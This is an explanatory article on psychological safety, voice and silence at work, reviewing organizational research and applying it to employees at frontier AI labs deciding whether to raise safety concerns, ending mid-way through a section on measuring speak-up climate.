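# Psychological safety and speaking up in AI research teams

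## What do psychological safety, voice and silence mean?

Psychological safety is a shared belief among members of a team that they can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error, asking for help or disagreeing, without embarrassment or punishment. Organizational researchers study it to explain why some employees speak up about a problem at work while others who have noticed the same problem say nothing. The question also arises at companies that build advanced AI, where a researcher or engineer may be the first to see a danger in a model and has to decide whether to tell anyone. Most of the evidence comes from other workplaces, and much of the modern research goes back to a study of drug errors in two hospitals.

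### The hospital study

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, joined a group of medical researchers who were measuring how often hospitals made medication errors. She tested whether units with better leadership and working relationships made fewer errors, and published the result in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight hospital units by reading charts and visiting every day, and by collecting confidential written reports. Edmondson sent 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists a survey about their unit, based on one for cockpit crews, and 159 returned it.

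The better units turned out to have more detected errors. Rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and units with higher rates tended to rank higher on the nurse manager's coaching (a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings), relationships within the unit (0.74) and perceived performance (0.76). In *The Intelligent Failure that Led to the Discovery of Psychological Safety*, published by Behavioral Scientist, Edmondson recalls then wondering whether the better teams were reporting more of their mistakes rather than making more. That would mean the larger study was not measuring the true error rate. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who had brought her into the project, was very skeptical at first.

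Edmondson then hired a research assistant, Andy Molinsky, who knew neither the error counts nor her new hypothesis. Molinsky spent several days in each unit and ranked the eight by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking was close to the ranking by detected errors, except for one unit that was clearly out of place. One nurse said of mistakes that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager," while a nurse in another team at the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while those in the open units often wore scrubs and talked with staff about their own mistakes.

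The best statistical support for the reporting explanation comes from separating the errors by how they were discovered. Among errors known only because someone volunteered them, the correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.79. Among errors that chart review also found, it was 0.31, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero in so small a sample. If the well-led units had really been more careless, the charts should have shown it too. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to leadership or teamwork.

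The direct measures of willingness to report had weaker correlations with detected errors, at 0.55 for a willingness score and 0.44 for a survey item on whether the unit holds mistakes against people. Neither correlation was significant across eight units, although Edmondson's later account presents the second as support for her idea. The study could not count undetected errors, so it cannot show that open units make fewer mistakes, a possibility Edmondson treated as speculation. She concluded only that willingness to report errors varies between units with how open their leaders seem. A manager who compares units by their error reports may therefore give the best rating to the unit where staff hide the most errors.

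### Where the idea came from

The phrase "psychological safety" was about three decades old by 1996, though Edmondson did not yet use it. Schein and Bennis (1965), in *Personal and Organizational Change Through Group Methods*, wrote about a form of training called T-groups. In a T-group, a small group meets with a trained facilitator but no fixed structure, and its members try out new ways of behaving. Schein and Bennis argued that people change their behavior only when they feel safe enough to experiment and to expose their uncertainty, and they called this condition psychological safety. Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, quote Schein and Bennis's description of a setting that "encourages provisional tries and which tolerates failure without retaliation, renunciation, or guilt."

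William Kahn extended the idea from training to ordinary work. *Psychological Conditions of Personal Engagement and Disengagement at Work* (1990) draws on field studies of summer camp counselors and members of an architecture firm to ask when people put themselves fully into a role and when they hold back. Kahn concluded that people tacitly weigh how meaningful and how safe it is to engage, and whether they have the energy and resources to do so. He defined safety as a person's sense that they can express themselves and use their abilities in a role "without fear of negative consequences" to their self-image, standing or career. Status mattered throughout his material. People withdrew faster from conflict with a superior than with a peer, and those in low-status roles had the least room to put themselves into their work. Kahn intended the study to be descriptive, and his ratings illustrate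 his theory but do not test it.

Kahn's definition concerns what one person feels. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) applied the concept to groups and gave the definition that most later researchers use: "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking." She did so partly because neighboring units in the same hospital organization had such different expectations. Members of a team have the same leader, work under the same constraints and see the same events. When a colleague admits a mistake in a meeting, everyone present sees what happens next, and they tend to draw the same lesson from it. If that is right, survey answers should be more alike within teams than between them, which Edmondson could check.

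Psychological safety is easy to confuse with related concepts, the closest of which is trust. In her 2004 chapter *Psychological Safety, Trust, and Learning in Organizations*, Edmondson explains that trust concerns whether someone else's future actions will be favorable, while psychological safety concerns whether others will give you the benefit of the doubt after you ask a question or make a mistake. Trust can also exist between just two people, whereas psychological safety describes a team's climate. Cohesion is also different and can undermine psychological safety, because members of a close-knit group may avoid disagreement to stay close.

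Edmondson also wrote that psychological safety does not mean permissiveness or constant good cheer. She described people in a safe team as comfortable being themselves. That comfort comes from how they expect others to react, and their conversations can still be uncomfortable. One team leader she interviewed praised members because they "bring conflict up directly." Psychological safety is also compatible with high standards. The nurse who was never afraid to tell her manager explained that mistakes with such toxic drugs are serious. Kahn counted clear norms among the sources of safety because people who know the boundaries can act freely within them.

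### The 1999 study of 51 teams

Edmondson tested the idea at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, which she called "Office Design Incorporated." The teams included groups of managers and their direct reports, self-managed production and sales teams, and temporary teams that developed products or ran projects. She first observed eight team meetings and conducted 17 interviews, then used what she heard to write survey questions. The survey, which included a seven-item scale for psychological safety, was completed by 427 people in 51 teams. Two or three managers who received each team's work, but were not on the team, were asked to rate how it learned and performed, and 135 responded. A second researcher, who had not seen the survey results, interviewed 31 other managers about how the company had set up the teams. Finally, Edmondson returned to seven teams that had scored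 especially high or low on learning.

In her model, a leader who coaches the team and an organization that gives it information and resources make the team psychologically safer. Safety leads to what she called learning behavior: asking for feedback or help, talking about errors, and experimenting. Learning behavior leads to better performance. The model includes no direct effect of safety on performance, since feeling safe is not enough for a team to satisfy its customers.

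The survey answers clustered by team. The intraclass correlation, which measures how much members of a team agree with each other and differ from other teams, was 0.39 for psychological safety and 0.03 for internal motivation, which one would expect to depend on the individual. Differences in safety accounted for 63% of the variation between teams in learning behavior when members rated it, and 35% when the outside managers did. The 35% figure deserves more weight because the managers had not answered the questions about safety, whereas a cheerful team member may rate everything about the team highly.

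Learning behavior accounted for 26% of the variation in outsiders' ratings of performance. To test whether learning behavior links safety to performance, Edmondson put both safety and learning behavior into one regression. When safety was the only predictor, each extra point of safety was associated with a performance rating 0.67 points higher. With learning behavior included, that figure fell to 0.25 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while learning behavior remained significant. This is the pattern one would expect if safety improves performance through learning.

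Two of the teams illustrate what the numbers mean. The Stain Team, a self-managed production group, kept losing members to other jobs in the plant and often had only two or three people to do the work of six. One member recalled that the team used to respond to a complaint about drips on a part by looking for a fault in whoever complained, but now thanked the person and fixed the part. In the Publications Team, which prepared brochures for dealers, a long-serving member said that the leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well." Members kept to their own assignments, and some planned to leave.

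Edmondson had also expected team efficacy, the belief that the team can do its job, to matter. She reasoned that people deciding whether to reveal an error want to know both that the others will not reject them and that the team can do something useful with the information. Efficacy did predict learning behavior when she looked at it alone. Once she took safety into account, it added nothing to predictions of learning as members reported it, but it still helped predict learning as outsiders rated it. The paper's abstract gives only the result for members' reports. The efficacy scale was also short and not very reliable, and low reliability tends to make an effect look smaller than it is.

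The distinction matters because an employee may feel safe and still stay silent out of futility, the belief that speaking up will change nothing. The 1999 study does not show how much futility affects whether people speak up, because its efficacy questions were about whether the team could reach its goals. A team can be sure of that and still doubt that management will listen to a warning.

Edmondson measured everything at roughly the same time, so the study cannot show what caused what. She thought the influence probably runs both ways, since a risk that goes unpunished makes the next one easier to take. The sample was small and came from a single company. Later researchers have also questioned how strong the effects are and whether safety always helps.

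### Voice, silence and whistleblowing

Learning behavior includes many activities that have little to do with warnings, such as inviting customers to comment on a design. Researchers who study speaking up use the term *voice* for choosing to raise an idea, problem or concern with someone at work who might act on it. Psychological safety is a belief and voice is an act, and either can occur without the other. For example, a nurse in a unit where speaking up feels risky may still challenge a surgeon because the patient is about to die, while staff in a psychologically safe unit may raise no concerns for weeks because nothing is wrong.

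Edmondson's 1996 paper begins with a heart surgery patient who had a bag of lidocaine, a heart-rhythm drug and anesthetic, hanging in place of heparin, which prevents clots. At least six professionals had shared responsibility for the patient before an evening nurse noticed the error. If a nurse proposed storing the two drugs on different shelves, that would be *promotive voice*, which suggests an improvement. Saying that this patient is receiving the wrong drug is *prohibitive voice*, which warns of something harmful. Warnings are usually harder to give because they imply that somebody, often somebody senior, has made a mistake, and because they may stop work that others want to finish. Most safety concerns are prohibitive, so a team that makes many suggestions may still be poor at hearing warnings.

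*Silence* means withholding a concern that one has. A nurse who notices the label on the bag, hesitates and walks on is silent in this sense, but one who looks at the bag without noticing the label is not. Silence is hard to study because the two cases look alike to an observer. Researchers mostly have to ask people afterwards what they kept to themselves, or stage a situation in which the researchers know what there was to notice. People's expectations also matter before any particular concern arises. A unit's *speak-up climate* is what its members jointly expect to happen to someone who raises a concern.

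*Whistleblowing* covers a narrower range of subjects than voice but often reaches a wider audience. A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organization who discloses conduct they believe to be illegal, dangerous or otherwise illegitimate to someone with the power to act on it, commonly a regulator, legislator or journalist. Researchers also speak of internal whistleblowing, in which the report goes to a compliance office or board, and this overlaps with voice. Voice is typically a remark to a colleague or manager during the work, when the problem may still be small and may involve no wrongdoing. Many whistleblowers go outside the organization only after speaking up in this way. The two also call for different remedies, since a law can forbid a company to fire a whistleblower but can do little about a team leader who shows impatience whenever a junior colleague asks a question.

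### How a frontier AI lab is organized

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their organization varies and changes often, but they broadly have three kinds of team. Research teams design the models and run the training, which can occupy a very large number of chips for months. Safety teams test what a model could help someone do, such as carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also study whether it behaves as its developers intend, and build safeguards and monitoring. Product teams turn the model into a chatbot, a coding tool or a service for other companies, and deal with customers and release dates. The launch review is the meeting or process in which the lab decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Staff from these teams bring test results and open problems to the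 review, and senior leaders usually have the last word. Labs commonly publish a safety report with a major model, often called a "system card" or "model card," which describes the tests and their results. An employee who is worried about a model can therefore speak up within their own team during training, to a safety team, in the launch review, or over the wording of the report.

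## What predicts whether an employee speaks up or stays silent?

An employee who has noticed a problem has to judge whether raising it would do any good and what it might cost. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, liken this to the way people decide about other behavior at work, by considering how likely each outcome is and how much they care about it. In its simplest form, the employee speaks up if

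p × b > q × c

Here p is the chance that speaking up gets the problem fixed, and b is how much the employee values the fix. q is the chance of a bad reaction, such as ridicule or a lost promotion, and c is how much that reaction would hurt. All four are the employee's estimates, and any may be wrong.

Suppose an engineer thinks that a colleague ran a safety test badly. She values a proper retest at 100 points, and a reputation as a troublemaker would cost her 40. What she does depends on p and q:

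| Situation | p | q | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Does she speak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management rarely acts | 0.02 | 0.50 | 2 | 20 | No |
| Management rarely acts, fear halved | 0.02 | 0.25 | 2 | 10 | No |
| Management often acts | 0.30 | 0.50 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| Management often acts but reacts harshly | 0.30 | 0.90 | 30 | 36 | No |
| Management often acts, harshness halved | 0.30 | 0.45 | 30 | 18 | Yes |

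If management rarely acts on concerns, halving the chance of a bad reaction from 0.5 to 0.25 would not persuade an employee to speak up. The chance would have to fall below 0.05. Even if she had no fear of a bad reaction, the effort of writing up the problem might outweigh an expected benefit of 2 points. If management listens but reacts harshly, the same halving would be enough to persuade her. A policy against retaliation could therefore work in one team and have no effect in another.

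The speaker bears any harm that comes from speaking up, while most of the benefit usually goes to other people, such as patients or customers. Employees weigh only the part of that benefit they care about, so they can rationally stay silent about very serious problems. The formula also leaves out emotion. Milliken and colleagues point to research showing that frightened people more easily recall information that fits their fear, and so may overestimate the danger of speaking. If they do, fear raises q.

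### What employees withhold, and why

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 part-time MBA students who worked full-time in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries. Of these, 34 recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a superior. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. Another 27% could speak up only to certain people or about certain issues, and most of this group felt free to discuss a specific task but not wider problems in the organization.

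The topic employees most commonly kept quiet about was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. Problems with the organization's processes or performance followed at 35%, then pay (27.5%), disagreement with company decisions (22.5%) and ethics or fairness (20%). Much of this would have been bad news for whoever heard it. One man at a nonprofit said he and his colleagues usually did not tell project directors about gaps in the research.

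When asked for their reasons, 30% of the 40 interviewees said they feared negative labels such as "troublemaker" or "complainer." Slightly fewer worried about damaging a relationship they relied on (27.5%), thought speaking up would be futile (25%), feared retaliation such as losing their job or a promotion (22.5%), or did not want to upset or embarrass someone else (20%). The ranking means little, since only two more people mentioned labels than futility. The more informative findings are that fear took several forms and that most interviewees did not mention dismissal or lost promotions.

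Milliken and colleagues suggest that being labeled a troublemaker could do an employee lasting damage, even without formal retaliation. Coworkers who see him that way take his questions in meetings as attempts to cause trouble. They also tell him less and cooperate with him less, which hurts his work and, in turn, his career. The researchers present this sequence as speculation, although several interviewees described parts of it. A woman in finance said that people who acquire such labels find it very hard to get work done, and that many of them leave.

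The interviewees had volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors, which may have attracted people with a story to tell. The researchers also asked mainly about times when people stayed silent. Employees who spoke up may have felt the same fears, and without interviews about those occasions, we can't tell which fears keep people silent. The study is good evidence of the reasons people give but weaker evidence of what predicts their behavior.

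### Shared beliefs and untested rules

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, proposed that features of an organization can lead many of its employees to withhold information about problems. On their account, employees talk to each other, watch what happens to their colleagues, and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Silence can then strengthen the belief, because nobody sees a concern raised and resolved. They also warned that employees who come to feel helpless may lose interest in their work.

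Their paper is theoretical, but the later interviews are consistent with it. Of the 34 people who had stayed silent, 26 thought colleagues knew about the same issue and also felt unable to raise it. Several had never suffered for speaking up themselves. One woman knew a colleague had gone to the boss and been told "you got what you deserved," and concluded that she would get nowhere either. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly.

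Employees may also hold such beliefs without having seen anything happen to anyone. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied what they call implicit voice theories, which are beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where employees were reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. They then used surveys to see how widely people hold the beliefs behind this reluctance. A reader's summary of the paper, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five:

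- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take a suggestion to change it as personal criticism.
- One needs solid data or a ready solution before speaking.
- One should not bypass the boss.
- One should not embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up has bad consequences for one's career.

Detert and Edmondson could explain silence better when they measured these beliefs than with other predictors alone. Some of the rules are sometimes reasonable. A manager who first hears of a problem when her own director asks about it may well resent the person who went over her head. But people apply such rules without checking whether they hold for their current manager. In terms of the calculation, they bring a high q from elsewhere. Researchers have suggested that people learn these rules early in life, which would explain why a team may stay quiet under a new manager who has never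 punished anyone. Telling the team that she is approachable may not help much if nobody has noticed that they are following a rule.

The rule about solid data differs from the others because it leads employees to drop a concern before they consider how their boss would react. Employees who follow it are more likely to raise well-documented problems than early warnings, which rarely have solid data behind them.

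*Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Trevino, 2010), a study based on 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational, found that employees' views about speaking up are influenced by their immediate manager and also by "skip-level" leaders, who are two or more levels above them. A team with an open leader can therefore stay silent if its members expect trouble from her superiors or think she will be unable to persuade them.

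### Why silence is not simply low voice

Over a year, the same employee can speak up often and also stay silent often, because they meet many problems. An engineer who notices 20 problems, raises ten and withholds ten shows more voice and more silence than a colleague who notices two, raises one and withholds one. Many researchers have treated silence as the absence of voice, which is right only for a single problem at a single moment, when an employee either mentions it or keeps it back.

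Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a correlation of only −0.15 between voice (speaking up) and silence. If silence were the opposite of voice, the correlation would be close to −1. According to a research summary on the website Psych Safety, the evidence came from 162 papers, with more than 50,000 respondents for voice but only about 12,500 for silence.

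Voice and silence also had different main predictors. Perceived impact is the belief that speaking up can change something, roughly the opposite of futility. It accounted for 67% of the explained variation in voice, and psychological safety accounted for 28%. For silence, safety accounted for 85% and perceived impact for 11%. These percentages are shares only of the variation that the analysis explained, which may be a modest part of all the differences between employees.

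Sherf and colleagues explain the difference with a theory from personality research, in which one system in the brain drives people toward rewards and another makes them avoid threats. People speak up to make something better, so they respond mostly to the prospect of success, whereas withholding is a way to stay out of trouble and depends mostly on perceived danger. Sherf and colleagues link even prohibitive voice, which means warning about harm, to the reward-seeking system, because the person who gives the warning is taking a risk to achieve something for the group.

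This seems to conflict with the calculation above, in which p and q both affect every decision. Both can hold if beliefs about impact also change how many problems people look for. An employee who expects results may search for flaws and think up improvements, and so raise more concerns without withholding fewer. One who expects nothing to change may stop looking, and would then report little voice but perhaps also little silence, because they no longer think they are holding anything back.

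The researchers followed the meta-analysis with a six-month panel study, in which they repeatedly asked the same people about their beliefs and behavior. Perceived impact and safety predicted later voice and silence in the same pattern as in the meta-analysis. Earlier voice and silence did not predict later beliefs, which makes it less likely that the influence runs only from behavior to beliefs. A panel study still cannot rule out another cause, such as a change in workload or manager, that changes both.

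If Sherf and colleagues are right, protection from punishment and anonymous channels should reduce silence, while visible action on earlier suggestions should increase voice. A team that raises plenty of ideas may also be withholding a good deal. Counting ideas would not reveal this, so a manager would have to ask what people have decided not to mention.

Staying silent may also harm employees themselves. Sherf and colleagues found that burnout was much more strongly associated with silence than with voice. A later meta-analysis of 84 studies, *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, found an overall correlation of 0.36 between burnout and more silence and less voice. Exhausted employees may be less willing to start a difficult conversation, so the correlation does not show that silence causes burnout.

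### Leaders, status and the size of the effects

Leadership may be one of the best-supported influences on whether employees speak up, according to a review from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP). Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* describes a much-cited 2007 study in which James Detert and Ethan Burris collected data from 3,149 crew members and 223 shift managers in a restaurant chain over ten months. They compared a manager's openness, which means listening to ideas, considering them fairly and sometimes acting on them, with a more general ability to inspire people. Openness predicted speaking up more consistently. Crew members under open managers felt psychologically safer, which helped to explain why they spoke up more, and leadership mattered most for the best performers.

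Openness in this sense should raise p as well as lower q, while a manager's promise not to get angry addresses only q.

Status matters too. In *Making It Safe* (2006), Ingrid Nembhard and Amy Edmondson found that neonatal intensive care staff in higher-status professions felt safer than others. The gap was smaller where leaders were inclusive, meaning they invited contributions and showed they valued them. Rank has a particularly strong effect in operating rooms, but it also affects offices. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 32.5% of people attributed their silence partly to their lack of experience, tenure or rank.

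Demographic differences may matter less than people expect. *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*, a summary of research by Detert, Burris and David Harrison, reports a survey of 439 full-time employees in which withholding did not differ by gender, education or income. This does not contradict the findings on status, because income is a poor guide to someone's place in a particular team, and a highly paid engineer may still be the most junior person on hers.

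The largest collection of effect sizes is the meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues, which covers 136 independent samples with over 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. The correlations below show how strongly psychological safety is associated with other features of work. Frazier and colleagues adjusted them upward to allow for imprecise questionnaires. A dash means that they report no figure for groups.

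| What goes with psychological safety | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| *Possible causes* | | |
| Clear roles | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Support from peers | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Autonomy | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Good relations with the leader | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Inclusive leadership | 0.36 | – |
| Proactive personality | 0.35 | – |
| Emotional stability | 0.17 | – |
| *Possible results* | | |
| Learning behavior | 0.62 | 0.52 |
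| Information sharing | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Voice | 0.31 | – |

Voice has one of the weaker associations with safety in the table. The correlation is 0.31 (0.27 before adjustment), based on eight samples with 4,758 people, so differences in safety account for about 10% of the differences in voice. Frazier and colleagues also define voice as making suggestions for improvement, so the correlation provides little direct evidence about warnings. Still, it agrees with Sherf and colleagues' finding that safety is only part of what makes people speak.

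Peer support and clear roles correlate more strongly with psychological safety than inclusive leadership does. The largest correlation in the analysis, 0.86 for how much people depend on each other's work, is suspect because it comes from five samples whose results varied widely, and the corresponding correlation among groups was 0.40.

The figures for leadership also depend on who answered the questions. For individuals, the correlation between safety and good relations with the leader was 0.45 when the same person rated both and 0.29 when different people did. For groups, it fell from 0.44 to 0.15. Leadership still appears to matter at the lower figures, but training managers may not produce a large improvement.

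Frazier and colleagues also tested whether safety has predictive value beyond a good relationship with the leader. For citizenship behavior, which means helpful acts outside the job description and includes voice, safety explained a further 5% of the variation beyond the relationship, while the relationship explained a further 10% beyond safety. Good leaders therefore seem to encourage such behavior in ways other than making people feel safe, perhaps by acting on the problems people bring them.

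The factors that predict psychological safety may depend on national culture. Frazier and colleagues grouped countries by uncertainty avoidance, the degree to which people find ambiguity threatening. A supportive workplace had a correlation of 0.71 with safety in high-scoring countries, such as Germany, Japan and Israel, and 0.35 in a group that includes the United States, Canada and China. Good relations with the leader had a weaker correlation with safety in the high-scoring countries (0.30) than in the other group (0.44). Each comparison included only four samples from the high-scoring countries, so these differences are suggestive at best.

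Researchers now agree in fairly general terms on what influences psychological safety. *An Umbrella Review of Relational Enablers of Psychological Safety* (Gonzalez, Chowdhury and colleagues, January 2026) combined 11 earlier reviews from health care, organizational psychology and management. It identified four kinds of influence: how leaders behave, how inclusive and cooperative the team is, how far people trust each other and communicate openly, and individual qualities such as experience and emotional intelligence. Because reviews from separate fields found the same influences, it is reasonable to treat their association with psychological safety as settled.

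The size of each influence is much less certain. Only five of the 11 reviews assessed the quality of the studies they included, and they mostly rated that quality fair to good. When reviews draw on the same studies, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were different. Gonzalez and colleagues looked for influences on psychological safety, so their results do not establish what makes people speak up.

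### Suggestions and warnings

An employee who proposes a better way to schedule tests (promotive voice) takes a smaller risk than one who says that last week's test was worthless (prohibitive voice). In *Psychological Antecedents of Promotive and Prohibitive Voice* (2012), Jian Liang, Crystal Farh and Jiing-Lih Farh surveyed Chinese retail employees twice to see whether the two kinds of voice have different causes. Psychological safety was most strongly related to later prohibitive voice, while promotive voice depended more on a felt obligation to bring about constructive change. According to Ethical Systems' *Speak up and call out culture*, such an obligation can sustain itself because employees who make suggestions come to see themselves as more valued members of the organization, which encourages them to make more.

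Employees may find it less rewarding to give a warning than to make a suggestion. According to Psych Safety's summary of Elizabeth Morrison's 2023 review of the field, suggesting improvements (promotive voice) increases the speaker's pride, while warning about problems (prohibitive voice) increases the speaker's anxiety. A manager who wants more warnings therefore cannot rely on the enthusiasm that produces suggestions, and has more reason to worry about psychological safety.

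Employees are also partly right to expect a poor reception. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), Ethan Burris compared how managers respond to employees who challenge existing practice and employees who support it. Managers rated the challengers as worse performers and were less likely to back their ideas, because they saw them as more threatening and less loyal. A challenge can therefore both reduce p and increase q. A 2017 meta-analysis by Melissa Chamberlin, Daniel Newton and Jeffery LePine found that employees who made suggestions (promotive voice) tended to get better performance ratings, while those who gave warnings (prohibitive voice) tended to get worse ones.

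Burris's distinction differs slightly from the one between promotive and prohibitive voice. A proposal to replace a manager's favorite project is promotive and highly challenging, whereas a warning that someone is about to break an agreed safety rule is prohibitive but supports existing practice. If Burris is right, an employee can make a manager more receptive to a warning by connecting it to a standard the manager already accepts, though this is only possible where such a standard exists.

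By contrast, *Speaking up and moving up* reports a survey and two experiments in which people gave higher status to employees who spoke up than to those who did not. They judged the speakers more confident and competent, and in two of the three studies more helpful. These results are compatible with the earlier ones if the reward for speaking up depends on the message and on who hears it. Colleagues may admire someone for raising a problem that the responsible manager did not want to hear about. An employee who wants a promotion will care more about the manager's opinion, since managers write the performance reviews.

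### How colleagues affect the decision

Several people often know about the same problem, and each may leave it to the others to raise. Insiya Hussain and colleagues found in *The Voice Bystander Effect* (2019) that employees were less likely to raise an issue when they thought their peers also knew about it, because they felt less personal responsibility for doing so. The name comes from research on emergencies, in which a person may be slower to help when others are present.

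The effect can arise even among people who reason carefully. Suppose six engineers know about the bad test, management often acts on reports, and each engineer faces the figures in the third row of the table at the start of this section. One report is enough, but anyone who speaks up expects to lose 20. An engineer who was the only one to know would speak up, because the expected benefit of 30 exceeds that loss. With six, each hopes that another will do it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma.

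In the symmetric solution, each engineer speaks with the same probability s, which makes speaking and staying silent equally attractive. Speaking yields 30 − 20 = 10. Staying silent yields 30 if at least one of the other five speaks, so its expected payoff is 30 × [1 − (1 − s)⁵]. Setting the two payoffs equal gives (1 − s)⁵ = 2/3, so s is about 8%. The probability that all six stay silent is (1 − s)⁶, or about 61%, even though any one of them would certainly have reported the problem if alone.

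The example is exaggerated, since real engineers can talk to each other and a manager may take a problem more seriously when several people raise it. Still, it suggests that making a concern widely known within a team does not guarantee that anyone outside will hear of it. Giving one person the job of reporting the concern removes the dilemma.

Employees seem more willing to speak up after hearing that a colleague has done so, whereas knowing that a silent colleague has the same information has the opposite effect. *If they can do it, so can I* (2025) uses data from 829 Dutch workers to study how seeing or hearing about coworkers' experiences of speaking up affects a person's own willingness to express dissatisfaction. It calls the possible result a spiral of voice. A colleague's experience gives observers evidence about p and q without their having to speak up themselves.

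*My manager endorsed my coworkers' voice* (Poulton, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment and a field study on employees who see a manager support a coworker's idea. These employees became more convinced that speaking up works, and spoke up more themselves. But they also felt more threatened, and some responded with counterproductive behavior to avoid the threat. This response was stronger among people who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious and upset.

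Employees whose ideas win support may also stay silent. Song and colleagues (2026) studied people who felt that their manager backed their suggestions more often than their coworkers' suggestions. According to Psych Safety's *Enviable Support*, these employees worried that their colleagues would envy them and withheld later ideas to keep the peace. An online experiment with 194 participants found a large effect on this worry, and field studies followed in China, the United States and the United Kingdom. The pattern of favored employees withholding ideas appeared among people who avoid disturbing relationships to protect themselves, but not among those who care little about surface harmony.

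The effect was small in the two better studies, which were also larger. The standardized indirect effect on silence through worry about envy was 0.07 and 0.05 in those studies, compared with 0.35 in the Chinese sample of 133 public employees. All the measures were self-reported. This evidence gives managers little reason to stop praising good suggestions, though they might avoid praising the same person every time.

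Psychological safety predicted voice but not silence in Song's data, the reverse of what one would expect from Sherf and colleagues' meta-analysis. A few samples do not outweigh 162 papers, but they make it harder to claim that safety always works mainly by reducing silence. Employees can withhold something for reasons other than fear of the boss, and questions about psychological safety may miss those reasons.

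Colleagues can also raise the chance that a concern leads to action after a manager has rejected it. In *The Voice Cultivation Process*, Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno followed a health care team for 31 months and recorded 208 ideas that members raised with people who had more authority. Most were rejected at first, but 49 that had seemed to fail were eventually put into practice with help from other team members who continued to support them. An employee who judges the chance of action from the first reaction in a meeting will therefore tend to underestimate it, though the low estimate may be right if nobody else in the room takes up the idea.

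## How is a speak-up climate measured?

Researchers usually study speak-up climate with questionnaires. They then have to decide whether several people's answers describe one shared climate, and whether those answers match what people do when they notice a problem.

### Edmondson's seven items

The most widely used questionnaire comes from Edmondson's 1999 study of 51 teams. Respondents rate how accurately each of seven statements describes their team, from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 7 ("very accurate").

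| Statement, in paraphrase | Scoring |
|---|---|
| The team often holds a mistake against you | Reversed |
| Members can raise problems and tough issues | Direct |
| People sometimes reject others for being different | Reversed |
| Taking a risk on this team is safe | Direct |
| Asking other members for help is difficult | Reversed |
| Nobody would deliberately undermine my efforts | Direct |
| The team values and uses my skills and talents | Direct |

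Three of the seven statements describe an unsafe team, so a researcher subtracts the answers to those three from 8 before averaging. For example, answers of 2, 6, 2, 5, 3, 6 and 6 become 6, 6, 6, 5, 5, 6 and 6, which gives that person a score of 5.7. The team's score is the average of its members' scores. Edmondson mixed positive and negative statements to limit the effect of people who agree with whatever they read. She took some of the wording from her interviews. For instance, the statement about undermining echoes a product developer who said of his teammates, "They're not out to corrupt my success."

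Only one of the seven statements is directly about raising problems. None covers the belief that speaking up is futile or mentions managers above the team. The scale measures what Edmondson designed it to measure, but a company that wants to know whether warnings will reach its leaders needs to ask more questions.

### When does an average describe a team?

Two five-person teams can both average 5 on a question that uses the 7-point scale, even if members of one team give similar answers and members of the other are split.

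| Team | Answers | Average | Variance | r_wg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Split | 7, 7, 7, 2, 2 | 5 | 7.5 | −0.875, set to 0 |

The statistic r_wg, which researchers use to check for agreement within a group, compares the spread of the answers with the spread one would expect if people answered at random:

r_wg = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance expected from random answers)

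If all seven answers are equally likely, the expected variance is (7² − 1) ÷ 12 = 4. In the united team, the squared distances from the average add up to 2. Dividing that sum by 4 (one less than the number of members) gives a variance of 0.5, so r_wg is 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875. In the split team, the squared distances add up to 30 and the variance is 7.5, which is more than random answers would produce. The formula then gives −0.875, which researchers by convention report as zero.

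Many researchers accept a team average if r_wg is at least 0.70. This cutoff is less strict than it looks, because they usually calculate agreement over a whole scale with a formula that rises with the number of items. If *a* is the agreement on a typical item and *n* the number of items, the figure for the scale is

n × a ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × a)

With seven items and a weak typical agreement of 0.30, the result is 0.75, which passes. The random baseline also inflates agreement, because employees rarely use the whole range of answers. If people throughout a company choose among 4, 5 and 6 whatever their team is like, the variance expected by chance is only 0.67, and the united team's r_wg would fall from 0.875 to 0.25.

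When team members give very different answers to a survey, a researcher may leave the team out of the analysis because it has no shared climate to study. A manager should look more closely at that team, because the few people who gave low scores may be the only ones who have tried to raise something serious.

Agreement within a team also does not show that teams differ. If every team in a company answered 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, each would have an r_wg of 0.875, but knowing someone's team would tell you nothing about their answer. That is why researchers also use the intraclass correlation, which for teams of equal size is

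(B − W) ÷ (B + (k − 1) × W)

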